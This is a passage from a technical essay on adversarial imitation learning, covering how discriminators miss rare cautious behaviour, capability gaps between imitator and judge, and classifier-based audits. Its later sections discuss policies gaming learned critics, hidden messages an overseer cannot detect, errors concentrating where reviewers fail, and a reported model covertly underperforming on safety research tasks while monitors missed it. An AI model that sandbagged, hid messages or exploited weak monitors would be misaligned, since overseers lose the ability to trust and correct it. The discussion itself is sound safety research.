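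Most remedies for cloning weaken the link to past actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a benchmark for driving, describes one method that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples and another that penalises information about past actions in the network's internal representation. Such methods can remove information the imitator needs. The nurse's decision, for example, depends on whether the nurse has already given the patient a dose. Hiding all past actions would remove this information, but hiding only the most recent one probably would not.

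Other methods choose which parts of the past to keep. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* describes a 2026 method, BPP, in which a vision-language model picks out the frames that show important events. The imitator therefore depends on that model to identify those events correctly. Zeng and colleagues used a separate network for older frames and blanked out the features of the latest frames 30% of the time during training, which forced the policy to use the older ones.

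### Recurrent and whole-trajectory discriminators

A recurrent discriminator processes the steps in order and carries a summary forward, so it is not limited to a fixed window. It could keep the bit "an alarm has already sounded" for any number of steps, but it has to learn to do so during training. Because it can score every step, it can penalise the imitator at the step where the imitator ignores the second alarm.

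Another design scores the whole trajectory once. If the class F of such discriminators contains the test "no check during the shift", the probability of this harm under the imitator exceeds the demonstrator's by at most d_F, without the factor of T in single-step bounds. But learning becomes harder for the imitator, because a single score for a shift does not show which of the 100 steps was at fault.

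Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's survey describes TextGAIL, which applies whole-trajectory scoring to language. Each token is an action, and the discriminator compares a complete generated text with a human one. Because the training signal is very noisy, TextGAIL starts from a pretrained language model and updates it cautiously with reinforcement learning. The survey also covers SeqCIL, a driving method that addresses hidden influences on the demonstrator, such as mood. Its discriminator learns from segments of trajectories.

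A dataset also contains fewer whole trajectories than single steps. The sampling calculation for the theorem of Xu and colleagues uses 5.3 million independent examples. If the discriminator scores whole shifts, those examples become 5.3 million shifts, or 530 million steps. The real loss is smaller than a factor of 100, because steps within a shift are not independent.

### Inferred intentions

Some methods replace the history with a guess about the demonstrator's intention. In InfoGAIL, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it, the policy receives a random code along with the state. One code might represent overtaking on the left and another overtaking on the right. Another network predicts the code from the imitator's behaviour, and training rewards the imitator for making the code easy to predict. The discriminator does not receive the code.

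InfoGAIL's code suits a demonstrator who keeps to one strategy throughout an episode. If three pooled operators always check and three never do, two codes can reproduce both habits. The two-alarm demonstrator, however, changes its response within the shift, and a memoryless policy whose code stays fixed for the shift cannot learn "ignore, then check". With two equally likely codes, the policy can check both alarms under one code and neither under the other. It then averages one check per shift, so the single-step discriminator finds no difference, and the policy's response to an alarm reveals the code perfectly. This satisfies both parts of InfoGAIL's objective, but half of all shifts pass with no check, twice as many as if the policy flipped a coin at each alarm.

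Triple-GAIL requires demonstrations labeled with the strategy in use, and its discriminator takes the label as input along with the state and action. Labels such as "first alarm" and "second alarm" would let the discriminator detect the coin-flipping imitator. After training, however, a selector network has to supply the label. According to the survey, the selector takes a single state-action pair as input, which does not show how many alarms have sounded.

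## How rare cautious behaviour gets lost

Even a large discriminator that takes the whole history as input can give an imitator almost no incentive to copy behaviour the demonstrator rarely shows. Safety often depends on such behaviour, because people take many precautions only when a hazard appears.

### Dropped modes, low variety and missing data

A mode of a policy is a group of similar ways to behave, such as passing an obstacle on the left. Statisticians define a mode as a peak in the probability density of actions. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) points out that counting peaks can give the wrong number of behaviours, because a robot arm with spare joints can make nearly the same hand movement in many ways. An imitator drops a mode when it rarely or never behaves that way in situations where the demonstrator would. The environment determines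 when the machine operator's fault light comes on, so the imitator can drop only the operator's pause.

Low variety is a different fault and may do no harm. The imitator that replays 100 million stored trajectories has far less variety than its demonstrator, yet causes accidents at nearly the same rate. Averaging is another fault, in which a network that predicts one action per situation may steer straight at an obstacle that its demonstrators pass on either side. Such networks never succeeded on any of four synthetic tasks in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026). An imitator that drops one of these modes and always passes on the same side is safe. Dropping a mode becomes dangerous when the lost behaviour was the response to a hazard.

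The recordings may also lack the behaviour altogether. The fault light comes on in 1 shift in 200, so the probability that it never comes on in 50 recorded shifts is 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.78. We would need to record 598 shifts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that expert data is typically unavailable for rare edge cases, which matter most for safety tests.

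If the recordings contain no lit light, the discriminator sees lit lights only in the imitator's rollouts, so the ideal score is 1 for every action under a lit light. Pausing and carrying on both earn a reward of 0, and the imitator learns nothing about which to choose. Mode dropping, by contrast, happens when the recordings show the pause but the trained imitator does not reproduce it.

### How little a dropped response changes the loss

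Suppose a behaviour fills a share ρ of the demonstrator's episodes (here ρ is a single number, not an occupancy measure). The imitator does something else in those episodes and matches the demonstrator in all others. Let B be the distribution of the demonstrator's episodes of this kind and C the distribution of what the imitator does instead. For any discriminator f, the average scores differ by

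ρ · (E_B[f] − E_C[f]),

which is at most ρ times the range of the scores.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is just as insensitive. If the imitator replaces the cautious behaviour with something the demonstrator never does, the ideal discriminator makes no mistakes on the affected episodes and outputs 1/2 on the rest. Its average loss falls from log 2 to (1 − ρ) · log 2, so the divergence is ρ · log 2. If the imitator instead spreads that probability evenly over the demonstrator's other behaviour, the divergence is only about half as large for small ρ.

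For the imitator that never pauses, ρ is 0.005 over whole shifts. The ideal discriminator's loss falls from 0.6931 to 0.6897, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 50.25%. A discriminator that classifies single steps receives an even weaker signal, because a missing pause affects only one of a shift's 100 steps.

Chance differences between samples can easily exceed the 0.005 that the missing pauses contribute. For example, the frequency of an event that occurs in half of all shifts typically differs by about 0.02 between two samples of 1,000 shifts from the same operator.

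An ideal discriminator would still give the pause a high reward. If the imitator pauses at 1 in 100 lit lights, the demonstrator pauses 100 times as often, so the reward for a pause is log(1 + 100), or about 4.6. The reward is 0.69 for an ordinary step and 0 for carrying on under a lit light. But lit lights are so rare that pausing at every one would add only about 0.023 to an average reward of about 69 per shift.

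### What weakens the signal during training

Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, partly because engineers add a smoothness penalty that discourages steep changes in the score. If the score's slope is at most K, and the imitator replaces a fraction ρ of the expert's behaviour with behaviour a distance r away, their average scores differ by at most ρ · K · r. Suppose that on 1 trip in 200, a driver near a school presses the brake pedal further than usual, by a tenth of its full travel. If full travel is one unit and K = 1, an imitator that omits this extra braking changes the average score by at most 0.0005.

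Such restraints are common because adversarial training is unstable without them. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, used a slope penalty and switched off a random 20% of the discriminator's units at each training step. An unrestrained discriminator may also rely on an irrelevant difference. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, human motion data converted for a robot may contain sliding feet or limbs that sink into the floor, which the robot cannot reproduce. If a discriminator already separates every example by these artefacts, learning about a rare response will not improve its classification. Their method trains a second policy to follow the recordings in simulation and uses that policy's physically possible movements as the examples to match.

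Stopping early has a similar effect to smoothing. Suppose one weight affects only the score for "light on, machine running". Plain gradient descent moves this weight in proportion to how often the pair occurs, which is once in 20,000 steps. Bringing the score to a given level therefore takes 2,000 times as many updates as for a difference that affects 10% of steps. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients narrow this gap, but GAIL's discriminator received only 1,500 updates in the whole humanoid run. An engineer who stops training when accuracy comes within one percentage point of 50% may do so while the imitator still misses every pause.

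The policy update adds another difficulty, because reinforcement learning rewards only the actions that the imitator tries. An imitator that pauses at 1 in 100 lit lights does so once in 20,000 shifts. A round of 50,000 steps covers 500 shifts, so on average 40 rounds go by between pauses. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, proves a related bound for a policy that chooses from a list of options. For an option with probability π, the expected size of the update signal is at most

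2B · π · (1 − π),

where B is the most by which any option's reward can differ from the average, after scaling. The bound is B/2 for an option that the policy chooses half the time and about B/50 for one that it chooses 1 time in 100.

Towards the end of training, when the discriminator scores everything near 1/2, all behaviour earns about the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how policies often collapse onto a few of many equally rewarded trajectories. If the imitator abandons a common behaviour, the discriminator soon detects the change and raises the reward for that behaviour, but for a rare response this correction is weak and late.

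The discriminator can also forget that the imitator ignores the light. A batch of 5,000 imitator steps contains no lit light with probability 0.78, so most batches contain no evidence of this behaviour. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) addressed forgetting in language models in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-5 Chat and filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once during training, rather than six times without the old comparisons, and judged chat quality rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. Those scores do not measure whether any rare kind of answer survived.

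### Tail costs of simulated robots

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) gave the first direct evidence that GAIL's average score can hide bad episodes. It compared GAIL with its demonstrators on five simulated control tasks, using 50 trajectories from each policy. The main measure was conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 0.9 level is the average cost of the worst 10% of trajectories. The table turns these costs into rewards, so higher is better. Its last column shows results for the paper's own method, also called RAIL, which adds a penalty on tail costs during training.

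| Task | Demonstrator, worst 10% | GAIL, worst 10% | RAIL, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the demonstrator's on every task except Walker, but each figure rests on only about five trajectories. A sample of 50 would probably miss a failure as rare as the fault light, so the experiment concerns failures that occur in roughly a tenth of episodes. The results could come from an imitator that had lost the demonstrator's way of recovering from a stumble, or from one that was merely clumsy.

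### Hard braking, collisions and coverage in driving models

Hard braking is a more direct example of rare and often cautious behaviour. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL on recordings of American highway traffic and ran it 20 times in each of 1,000 ten-second scenes. Their best GAIL policy was closer to the human data than the other models on lane changes, collisions and time off the road, but not on braking harder than 3 m/s². They attributed this to the policy because it "rarely takes extreme actions". The imitator may have missed hard brakes because it failed to react to danger or because it kept out of danger. We cannot tell which from the simulation, because the surrounding cars mostly replayed their recorded paths.

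In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) generated demonstrations from four styles of simulated driver, including aggressive drivers and tailgaters. GAIL kept to the right style for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards that of an average driver.

In *Symphony*, Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) used 1.1 million recorded scenes from Waymo's cars to test MGAIL, a version of GAIL that computes gradients through a simulator with known equations. They measured coverage by simulating each scene 16 times and taking the distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one, so a smaller distance means better coverage.

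| Driver | Scenes with a collision | Time off the road | Distance to closest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.99% | 0.40% | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 16.65% | 2.16% | 2.16 m |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 0.83% | 3.95 m |
| MGAIL with route goals | 4.16% | 0.76% | 2.48 m |

MGAIL collided far less often than cloning but matched the recorded driver's behaviour less closely, as one would expect if it had dropped some behaviour. The collisions in the recordings are partly errors of perception. On a second measure, how sharply the chosen lanes curve at junctions, MGAIL matched the recordings better than cloning did on Waymo's private data but worse on its public dataset.

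*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), another Waymo study, measured failures by scene difficulty. It counted a ten-second scene as a failure if the car collided or left the road. MGAIL failed in 2.48% of all scenes and 7.28% of the hardest 1%, while cloning failed in 4.35% and 9.74%. Dropped behaviour may explain only part of the increase, because hard scenes are harder for any driver and the study does not give the human failure rate. Of 40 sampled MGAIL failures from the harder scenes, 16 were small side collisions. Lu and colleagues suspect that MGAIL ignores these because the driving otherwise looks realistic.

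### Adversarial training of language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the tendency behind mode dropping in a toy experiment. The teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 had several peaks, while the student's could have only a single bell-shaped peak. A student trained by likelihood spread its probability over all the numbers, whereas an adversarially trained one concentrated on the peaks it could reach. No training method could have made this student match the teacher, so the experiment shows which error each method tends to produce. It does not show that adversarial training discards modes a student could represent.

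Chi and colleagues consider the concentration an advantage. On 500 held-out prompts, their adversarially trained models were rated higher in quality than models trained only on the teacher's text. But losing a rare precaution would barely change those ratings. If the teacher adds a particular warning to 1 answer in 200, only two or three of the 500 prompts would call for it.

### Conditioning on the situation or the goal

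In *Symphony*, a separate network chooses a route for the car, and both the policy and the discriminator receive that route as an input. Igl and colleagues train the route network by maximum likelihood, so adversarial training cannot change how often the car turns left. The discriminator could easily detect a policy that went right whenever it received a left-hand route. With route conditioning, the distance to the closest simulation fell from 3.95 to 2.48 metres, as the table shows.

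Conditioning preserves only the differences the designer has labelled. Two drivers on the same route may differ in whether they give way, and Igl and colleagues leave measuring passing and yielding to future work. Conditioning alone does not help with the fault light, because the discriminator already receives the light as part of the state and examples with the light on remain just as rare.

The condition can also come from an example. For their four driving styles, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues inferred each driver's style from a stretch of driving just before the imitator took over, which gave the lowest error over 30 seconds. *ECoSim* (2026), a traffic simulator that does not use adversarial imitation, extracts a code from a recorded rare manoeuvre and reproduces it in a new scene. Someone must first record and select the manoeuvre.

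### Oversampling rare situations

Oversampling increases ρ itself. If half of the demonstrator's training shifts and half of the imitator's contain a lit light, the ideal discriminator's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.347 and its accuracy rises to 75% when the imitator never pauses. The engineer has to recognise lit lights in the recordings and create them in the simulator. Oversampling only the recordings would be a mistake, because the discriminator would learn to associate lit lights with the demonstrator, and the imitator cannot switch the light on.

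Lu and colleagues trained MGAIL on the hardest 10% of scenes. The failure rate on the hardest 1% fell from 7.28% to 4.21%, while the rate over all scenes hardly changed (2.48% and 2.45%). Training on only the hardest 1% did not reduce failures on those scenes any further, and it raised the failure rate over all scenes to 3.79%. Differences of about one percentage point on the hardest scenes are within the variation between training runs.

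A classifier trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict collisions and near misses was used to find the hard scenes. It can pick out only the kinds of danger that its labels represent. A hazard that nobody labelled, or that never caused trouble for the planner used in the classifier's simulations, would stay as rare as before.

### Tail-risk objectives and hand-written penalties

RAIL adds the conditional value at risk to GAIL's objective. Let Z be the total cost that the discriminator assigns to a trajectory. At level α, the added term is

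CVaR = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) ].

With α = 0.9, a trajectory in the worst tenth counts ten times as much as it would in a plain average. Raising α to 0.995 would focus the term on the worst 1 in 200 shifts, but a round of 500 shifts would include only two or three of these.

The designer must choose α and the weight of the added term, which Santara and colleagues tuned separately for each task. More fundamentally, the discriminator must already assign a high cost to the harmful trajectories. If it has not learned that running the machine under a lit light is unusual, the shifts in which this happens never enter the tail. RAIL lowers tail costs regardless of the demonstrator's tail costs, whereas *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) requires the imitator's tail cost to be no higher than the demonstrator's.

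An engineer who knows which behaviour is harmful can penalise it directly. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues added penalties for collisions, leaving the road and braking harder than 3 m/s², and all three became less frequent. The braking penalty illustrates the risk of this approach, since hard braking is sometimes the precaution one wants to preserve.

### Likelihood terms

A likelihood term, as in behavioural cloning, rewards the imitator for giving high probability to the recorded actions. For each recorded pause, it raises the pause's score in the policy network with a strength of 1 − π, where π is the imitator's current probability of pausing. At π = 0.01 this strength is 0.99, while the reinforcement learning signal is at most about B/50. The likelihood term is therefore strongest for recorded actions that the policy has almost stopped taking. The engineer doesn't need to know which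 behaviour is at risk, but the recordings must contain that behaviour and include the actions taken.

Lu and colleagues tested such a likelihood term with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a hand-written reward for staying on the road and away from other cars. After training on the hardest 10% of scenes, the policy failed in 4.33% of the hardest 1% of scenes without the term and in 2.59% with it. This is only indirect evidence for adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a discriminator.

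Chi and colleagues instead train the student with likelihood before the adversarial stage. Without this warm-up, the average rating of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 50.8 to 49.7 on the main test set. The student may learn the rare behaviour during the warm-up, but the warm-up doesn't stop later training from removing it. A likelihood term kept throughout training does, but giving it too much weight would bring back cloning's faults.

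### Other imitation methods

Advocates of adversarial imitation can reply that rare behaviour is hard for every imitation method. Cloning also weights each situation by its frequency, and it had more failures than MGAIL in both Waymo studies. An imitator can also lose a strategy when the demonstrations are balanced. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions step by step and have no discriminator. The demonstrations were well balanced between strategies, but on three tasks the most common strategy made up 96 to 98% of the policy's runs. On two tasks with four strategies, one strategy never appeared.

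*Physical AI* and similar surveys are right to ask for a diagnosis before blaming the method.

 *Physical AI* (2026) lists data coverage, training choices and changes between training and deployment as things to check.

Two difficulties do come from adversarial training itself. The first is a limit on the penalty for dropping a response. For the fault light, the ideal discriminator's loss can change by at most 0.0035 per shift, even if the imitator never pauses. The penalty under likelihood training is 0.023 per shift if the imitator pauses for 1 in 100 lit lights and 0.069 if it pauses for 1 in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability of pausing approaches zero.

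The other is that the imitator learns about the pause only by trying it, while the discriminator that scores it is still changing. In cloning, each recorded pause directly updates the policy every time it comes up in training, however unlikely the policy has made pausing. In GAIL, the recording first has to change the discriminator, and the imitator then has to pause when the light is on before the discriminator can reward it. If the imitator has almost stopped pausing by the time the discriminator learns to reward the pause, the reward may come too late to bring the behaviour back.

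## Harms that are harder to recognise than to produce

A discriminator can miss a fault that appears in half of what an imitator does if recognising the fault takes more skill than the discriminator has, or if the evidence lies outside its input. For example, a medical answer may be wrong in a way that only a specialist would see, and a program may contain a flaw that ordinary tests do not reveal.

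### Programs that sometimes freeze

In an invented example, a programmer writes stock-control programs for warehouses. Each program has one routine for deliveries and another for orders, and both must lock the same two files, A and B, before changing them. Half of the programmer's programs lock A first and half lock B first, but both routines in a program always use the same sequence. The imitator picks the sequence at random for each routine separately, with equal odds, so the two routines use different sequences in half of its programs. If those routines run at the same moment, each may lock one file and wait forever for the other, which freezes the program.

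In both sets, each routine locks A first in half of the programs, so a discriminator that judges each routine separately measures a distance of 0. A discriminator that compares the two routines measures a distance of 1/2. The comparison is easy when the routines are short, but in a large program the locking order may depend on many conditions. A routine with 40 yes-or-no branches has about a trillion possible paths. The flaw takes no skill to produce, but recognising it may require tracing a great many paths.

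### The capability argument

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a system that learns to answer questions as a particular human would. It trains against a second system that guesses whether the human wrote each answer. They warn that if the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical answers.

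1. An imitator that matches a trusted human in every respect that matters is about as safe as that human.
2. Adversarial training corrects only the differences that change the discriminator's score.
3. A difference changes the score only if the discriminator's input contains evidence of it and the discriminator can interpret that evidence.
4. A capable imitator can produce harmful behaviour that a less capable discriminator cannot tell from the human's.
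5. Safe imitation therefore needs a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator in the relevant respects.

A discriminator cannot detect a difference that its inputs don't show. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, checked only by a camera, a scale and a human observer. An object that merely looks and weighs like a sandwich would pass all three checks. A more skilled discriminator with the same inputs would do no better. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will work against highly capable systems. The same limit applies to effects outside the recordings. If the programmer also phones each warehouse to explain how to restart a frozen program, but the recordings contain only code, no discriminator can train the imitator to make the call.

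The discriminator needs to be only roughly "at least as capable" as the imitator. Recognition is sometimes much easier than production. For example, checking the factors of a large number is much easier than finding them. A discriminator may also identify flawed programs by an incidental feature, such as their layout, even if it cannot detect errors in how they use file locks. But the imitator can then change the layout and keep the flaw.

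In other cases recognition is harder than production, even for a more intelligent judge. *Informed oversight*, an article on supervising AI systems, gives the example of a weak agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits part of its solution. A stronger overseer may find other solutions and still be unable to tell whether the submitted part belongs to a complete one. Taylor and colleagues note that a system much less intelligent than a human could reword a plagiarised novel, and a human reader might struggle to find the source. The discriminator has to be better at recognising a particular fault than the imitator is at producing it, and greater general intelligence does not guarantee this.

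### Discriminators that outmatch the imitator

A very capable discriminator causes a different problem if the imitator cannot copy the demonstrator exactly. In Christiano's example from *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can fail almost exactly as the person does. An ideal discriminator recognises every slow success as the robot's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which training minimises, is 0.658 if the robot fails in 5% of attempts and 0.593 if it always fails, so training favours a robot that always fails.

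Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar failure in a video game. If only the human can collect a certain star, the discriminator may learn to check whether the star was collected. An imitator that keeps trying to collect it may score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator perform the task in a way the imitator can copy, which for the blocks would mean stacking them slowly. The warehouse programmer could use a single lock for both files, a rule that a weak imitator can follow and a weak discriminator can check. However, the programmer would have to know that the order of locks was a problem.

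The safety of this proposal still depends on whether the discriminator can recognise catastrophic consequences. Because a human would hardly ever do anything catastrophic, a discriminator with this ability will treat such consequences as evidence that the behaviour came from the imitator, and the imitator will learn to avoid them. Christiano adds that practical AI systems may be able to manipulate people while still unable to imitate them.

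### Language models trained against learned judges

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models against discriminators that are also language models, often called judges or critics. In Chi and colleagues' method, the judge starts as a copy of the student model with one extra output that scores the whole answer. It learns to score GPT-5 Chat's answer to a prompt above the student's, and the student's reward is the score the judge gives its answer. The judge therefore rewards resemblance to GPT-5 Chat, and nothing in its training indicates whether an answer is correct.

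Chi and colleagues also froze a trained judge and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, which the frozen judge rewarded although they looked little like the teacher's. The researchers report no such gaming when the judge kept training alongside the student. But the student still did not match the teacher's answer length, one of the simplest differences a judge could learn to detect. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens for a student with 14 billion parameters.

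| Test prompts | Teacher | Student before training | Likelihood training only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 329 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Dolly | 149 | 202 | 151 | 263 |
| SelfInst | 189 | 252 | 200 | 284 |
| Vicuna | 379 | 475 | 403 | 500 |

Chi and colleagues say that adversarial training keeps the student's original answer length. That fits the Vicuna prompts fairly well. On the LMSYS prompts, however, the student's answers were already about as long as the teacher's, and training added more than 100 tokens. GPT-4o, which rated the answers, still gave this student 52.1 on LMSYS and the teacher 51.7, so a high rating is poor evidence of a close copy. Chi and colleagues also considered answer length when they chose which saved version of each student to report, so answers may have become longer during training than the table shows.

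Larger judges did not improve the students' ratings. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion one lowered the smallest student's rating from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion judge lowered the 7-billion student's from 50.8 to 50.5. Chi and colleagues conclude that judge and student should be evenly matched. This is weak evidence against the capability argument, because a subtle flaw would hardly change the average ratings of chat answers.

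In the follow-up by Ma and colleagues, the students remained easy to recognise. Over 748 updates, the judge scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one 89% of the time on average, or 90% with their method of reusing old comparisons. Some of that accuracy may come from memorising the teacher's answers. When Ma and colleagues had the final judges from the two methods score the same answers, the rank correlation between the scores averaged 0.80. A judge's measure of resemblance to the teacher therefore depends partly on which student answers it was trained on.

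*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies adversarial training to reasoning. A single language model alternates between the roles of policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's, reasons in writing, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy's reward is highest when the critic picks the policy's answer as the expert's. Cai and colleagues expect the critic to need at least as much ability as the policy.

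A program can check the answers on two of the tasks, which allowed a comparison between the learned critic and a perfect one. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24, and checking one is easy. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Accuracy with a perfect check | Accuracy with the learned critic | Difference |
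|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 54.4% | 3.3 points |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 50.9% | 41.3% | 9.6 points |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 55.8% | 49.1% | 6.7 points |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 66.2% | 57.5% | 8.7 points |

The learned critic falls further short on tasks where checking is harder, as expected from the capability argument. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways and each accuracy has a standard error of up to two points.

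The policy gamed the critic by cycling through a fixed set of strategies that fooled it. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* had described how a discriminator trained only against the imitator's current strategy can lose every round. Cai and colleagues responded by drawing half of the critic's examples from the policy's earlier answers. Without this measure, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. They also found it hard to extract a stable set of standards from the critic, which may prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

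A judge can also learn to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), labelling all expert text as good and all of the model's text as bad encourages this. The paper's method counts the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. For the warehouse programs, a designer could show the judge the programmer's own code with one pair of locks reversed. But someone would first have to think of that flaw, and reasoning with a hidden error can still reach the right answer and so be counted as good.

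### Differences that no feasible check can find

Critics of the capability argument can reply that a difference does not matter to the user if no feasible check can find it. Computational indistinguishability makes this reply precise for harms that a feasible test could recognise from the record.

Real discriminators easily fall short of that standard. Suppose a flawed warehouse program freezes in 1 run in 10 million. A million test runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, but a company that runs the program 100 million times a day would see about 10 freezes daily. Suppose also that a feasible check for the flaw exists but needs more computation than the discriminator has. The reply succeeds only if the discriminator accounts for everything that will later happen to the output.

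The reply also fails if someone else has information that the discriminator lacks. Taylor and colleagues mention pictures that carry hidden messages to a third party. An overseer without the recipient's secret may be unable to tell such a picture from an ordinary one, even if it is more intelligent than the system that made the picture. The message can do harm even though the user sees nothing wrong. Where neither problem arises, the reply seems right.

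### Help for the discriminator

Designers could also give the discriminator an advantage, such as access to the imitator's internals, more time or human help.

*Informed oversight* attributes the failure of stronger overseers to thoughts that the agent may have had and the overseer did not. Seeing the agent's reasoning would remove this disadvantage, but only if the overseer understood how the agent represents it. In adversarial imitation, the human programmer supplies no network activations, so a discriminator that received the imitator's activations could tell the two sources apart by whether activations were present and ignore the code. Designers could instead use the activations in a separate monitor. For the warehouse programs, such a monitor might show that the imitator's second choice of lock does not depend on its first. It would not show a plan to cause freezes, because there is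 none. Somebody would still have to know that the two choices should agree.

Taylor and colleagues discuss a related suggestion that a system submit a report with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. Listing the order in which each routine locks its files would make the warehouse flaw obvious. They add that it is unclear what such reports should contain in general, since a format that exposes one kind of fault may leave out another.

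When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with ordinary supervised training (35.7%). Giving the critic time to reason therefore helped considerably. Extra time helps much less when a discriminator has to judge a program whose number of paths doubles with every branch, because doubling the time lets it handle only one more branch.

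*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human, who judges which one gave the most true and useful information. A judge who could not search the whole warehouse program can easily check the claim that two routines lock the files in opposite orders. In theory, perfect debaters allow a judge with limited computing time to settle far harder questions than the judge could alone. Real debaters first have to find the flaw. If they find none, how reassuring that is depends on how well they can search, because a short argument can prove that a program has a flaw but usually cannot prove that it has none.

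In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes giving the overseer hints. The proposal assumes that the set of possible hints is known and always includes one that would expose what the agent is concealing, and that the agent correctly models how it will be rewarded. Suppose overseers drew hints at random and 1 in a million exposed the conflicting locks. An agent that benefited from the flaw would be deterred only if it expected a penalty more than a million times as large as the benefit. The coin-flipping imitator does not plan ahead in this way, so it would learn only from the penalties it received, about one for every million flawed programs.

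### Whether the imitator would exploit the gap

An imitator gets no extra reward for a flaw that the discriminator cannot detect, and none for avoiding it. The warehouse imitator, for example, gets the same reward whether its locks agree or conflict. It therefore has no incentive to exploit the discriminator's weakness, but half of its programs may stay flawed however long training continues.

Training also changes which flaws remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10% of an imitator's programs have a flaw that the discriminator can detect and another 1% have one that it cannot. If training removes every detectable flaw, the total falls from 11% to 1%, but a reviewer with the same skills as the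 discriminator will find no flaws and may conclude that none are left.

An incentive can also arise indirectly. Suppose the programmer writes concise code, and the imitator can be equally concise only by omitting error checks whose purpose the discriminator cannot assess. Shorter programs then earn a higher reward, so the imitator omits more of the checks as training continues.

A capable model may also have unwanted tendencies from other training. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that its monitors mostly missed the gap.

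Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only to imitate humans could become dangerous in such ways. Cohen and Hutter examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten humanity with extinction, including one about deceptive behaviour during training, and reject all six. They consider supervised learning, which does not depend on a discriminator's skill. In the warehouse example, the programmer's second lock order always matches the first. An imitator that flips a coin for the second order therefore has a higher likelihood loss than one that has learned the rule, by log 2 (about 0.69) per program. This is true even if nobody knows that conflicting lock orders cause freezes. The imitator still has to be capable of learning the rule, but no second system has to recognise the harm.

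## Auditing a finished imitator with a fresh classifier

After training, an auditor can check whether the imitator still behaves differently from the demonstrator. The auditor collects new episodes from both and trains a new classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does better than chance on episodes it was not trained on, the two behave differently. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test.

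### The test step by step

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out a procedure that works as follows for imitation.

1. Collect equal numbers of episodes from the demonstrator and the imitator, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle the episodes and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. The auditor may try many designs, as long as the held-out episodes play no part in choosing between them.
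4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-out episodes.
5. Work out how likely such a high accuracy would be if the two distributions were equal. If this probability is below a level fixed beforehand, usually 5%, conclude that they differ.

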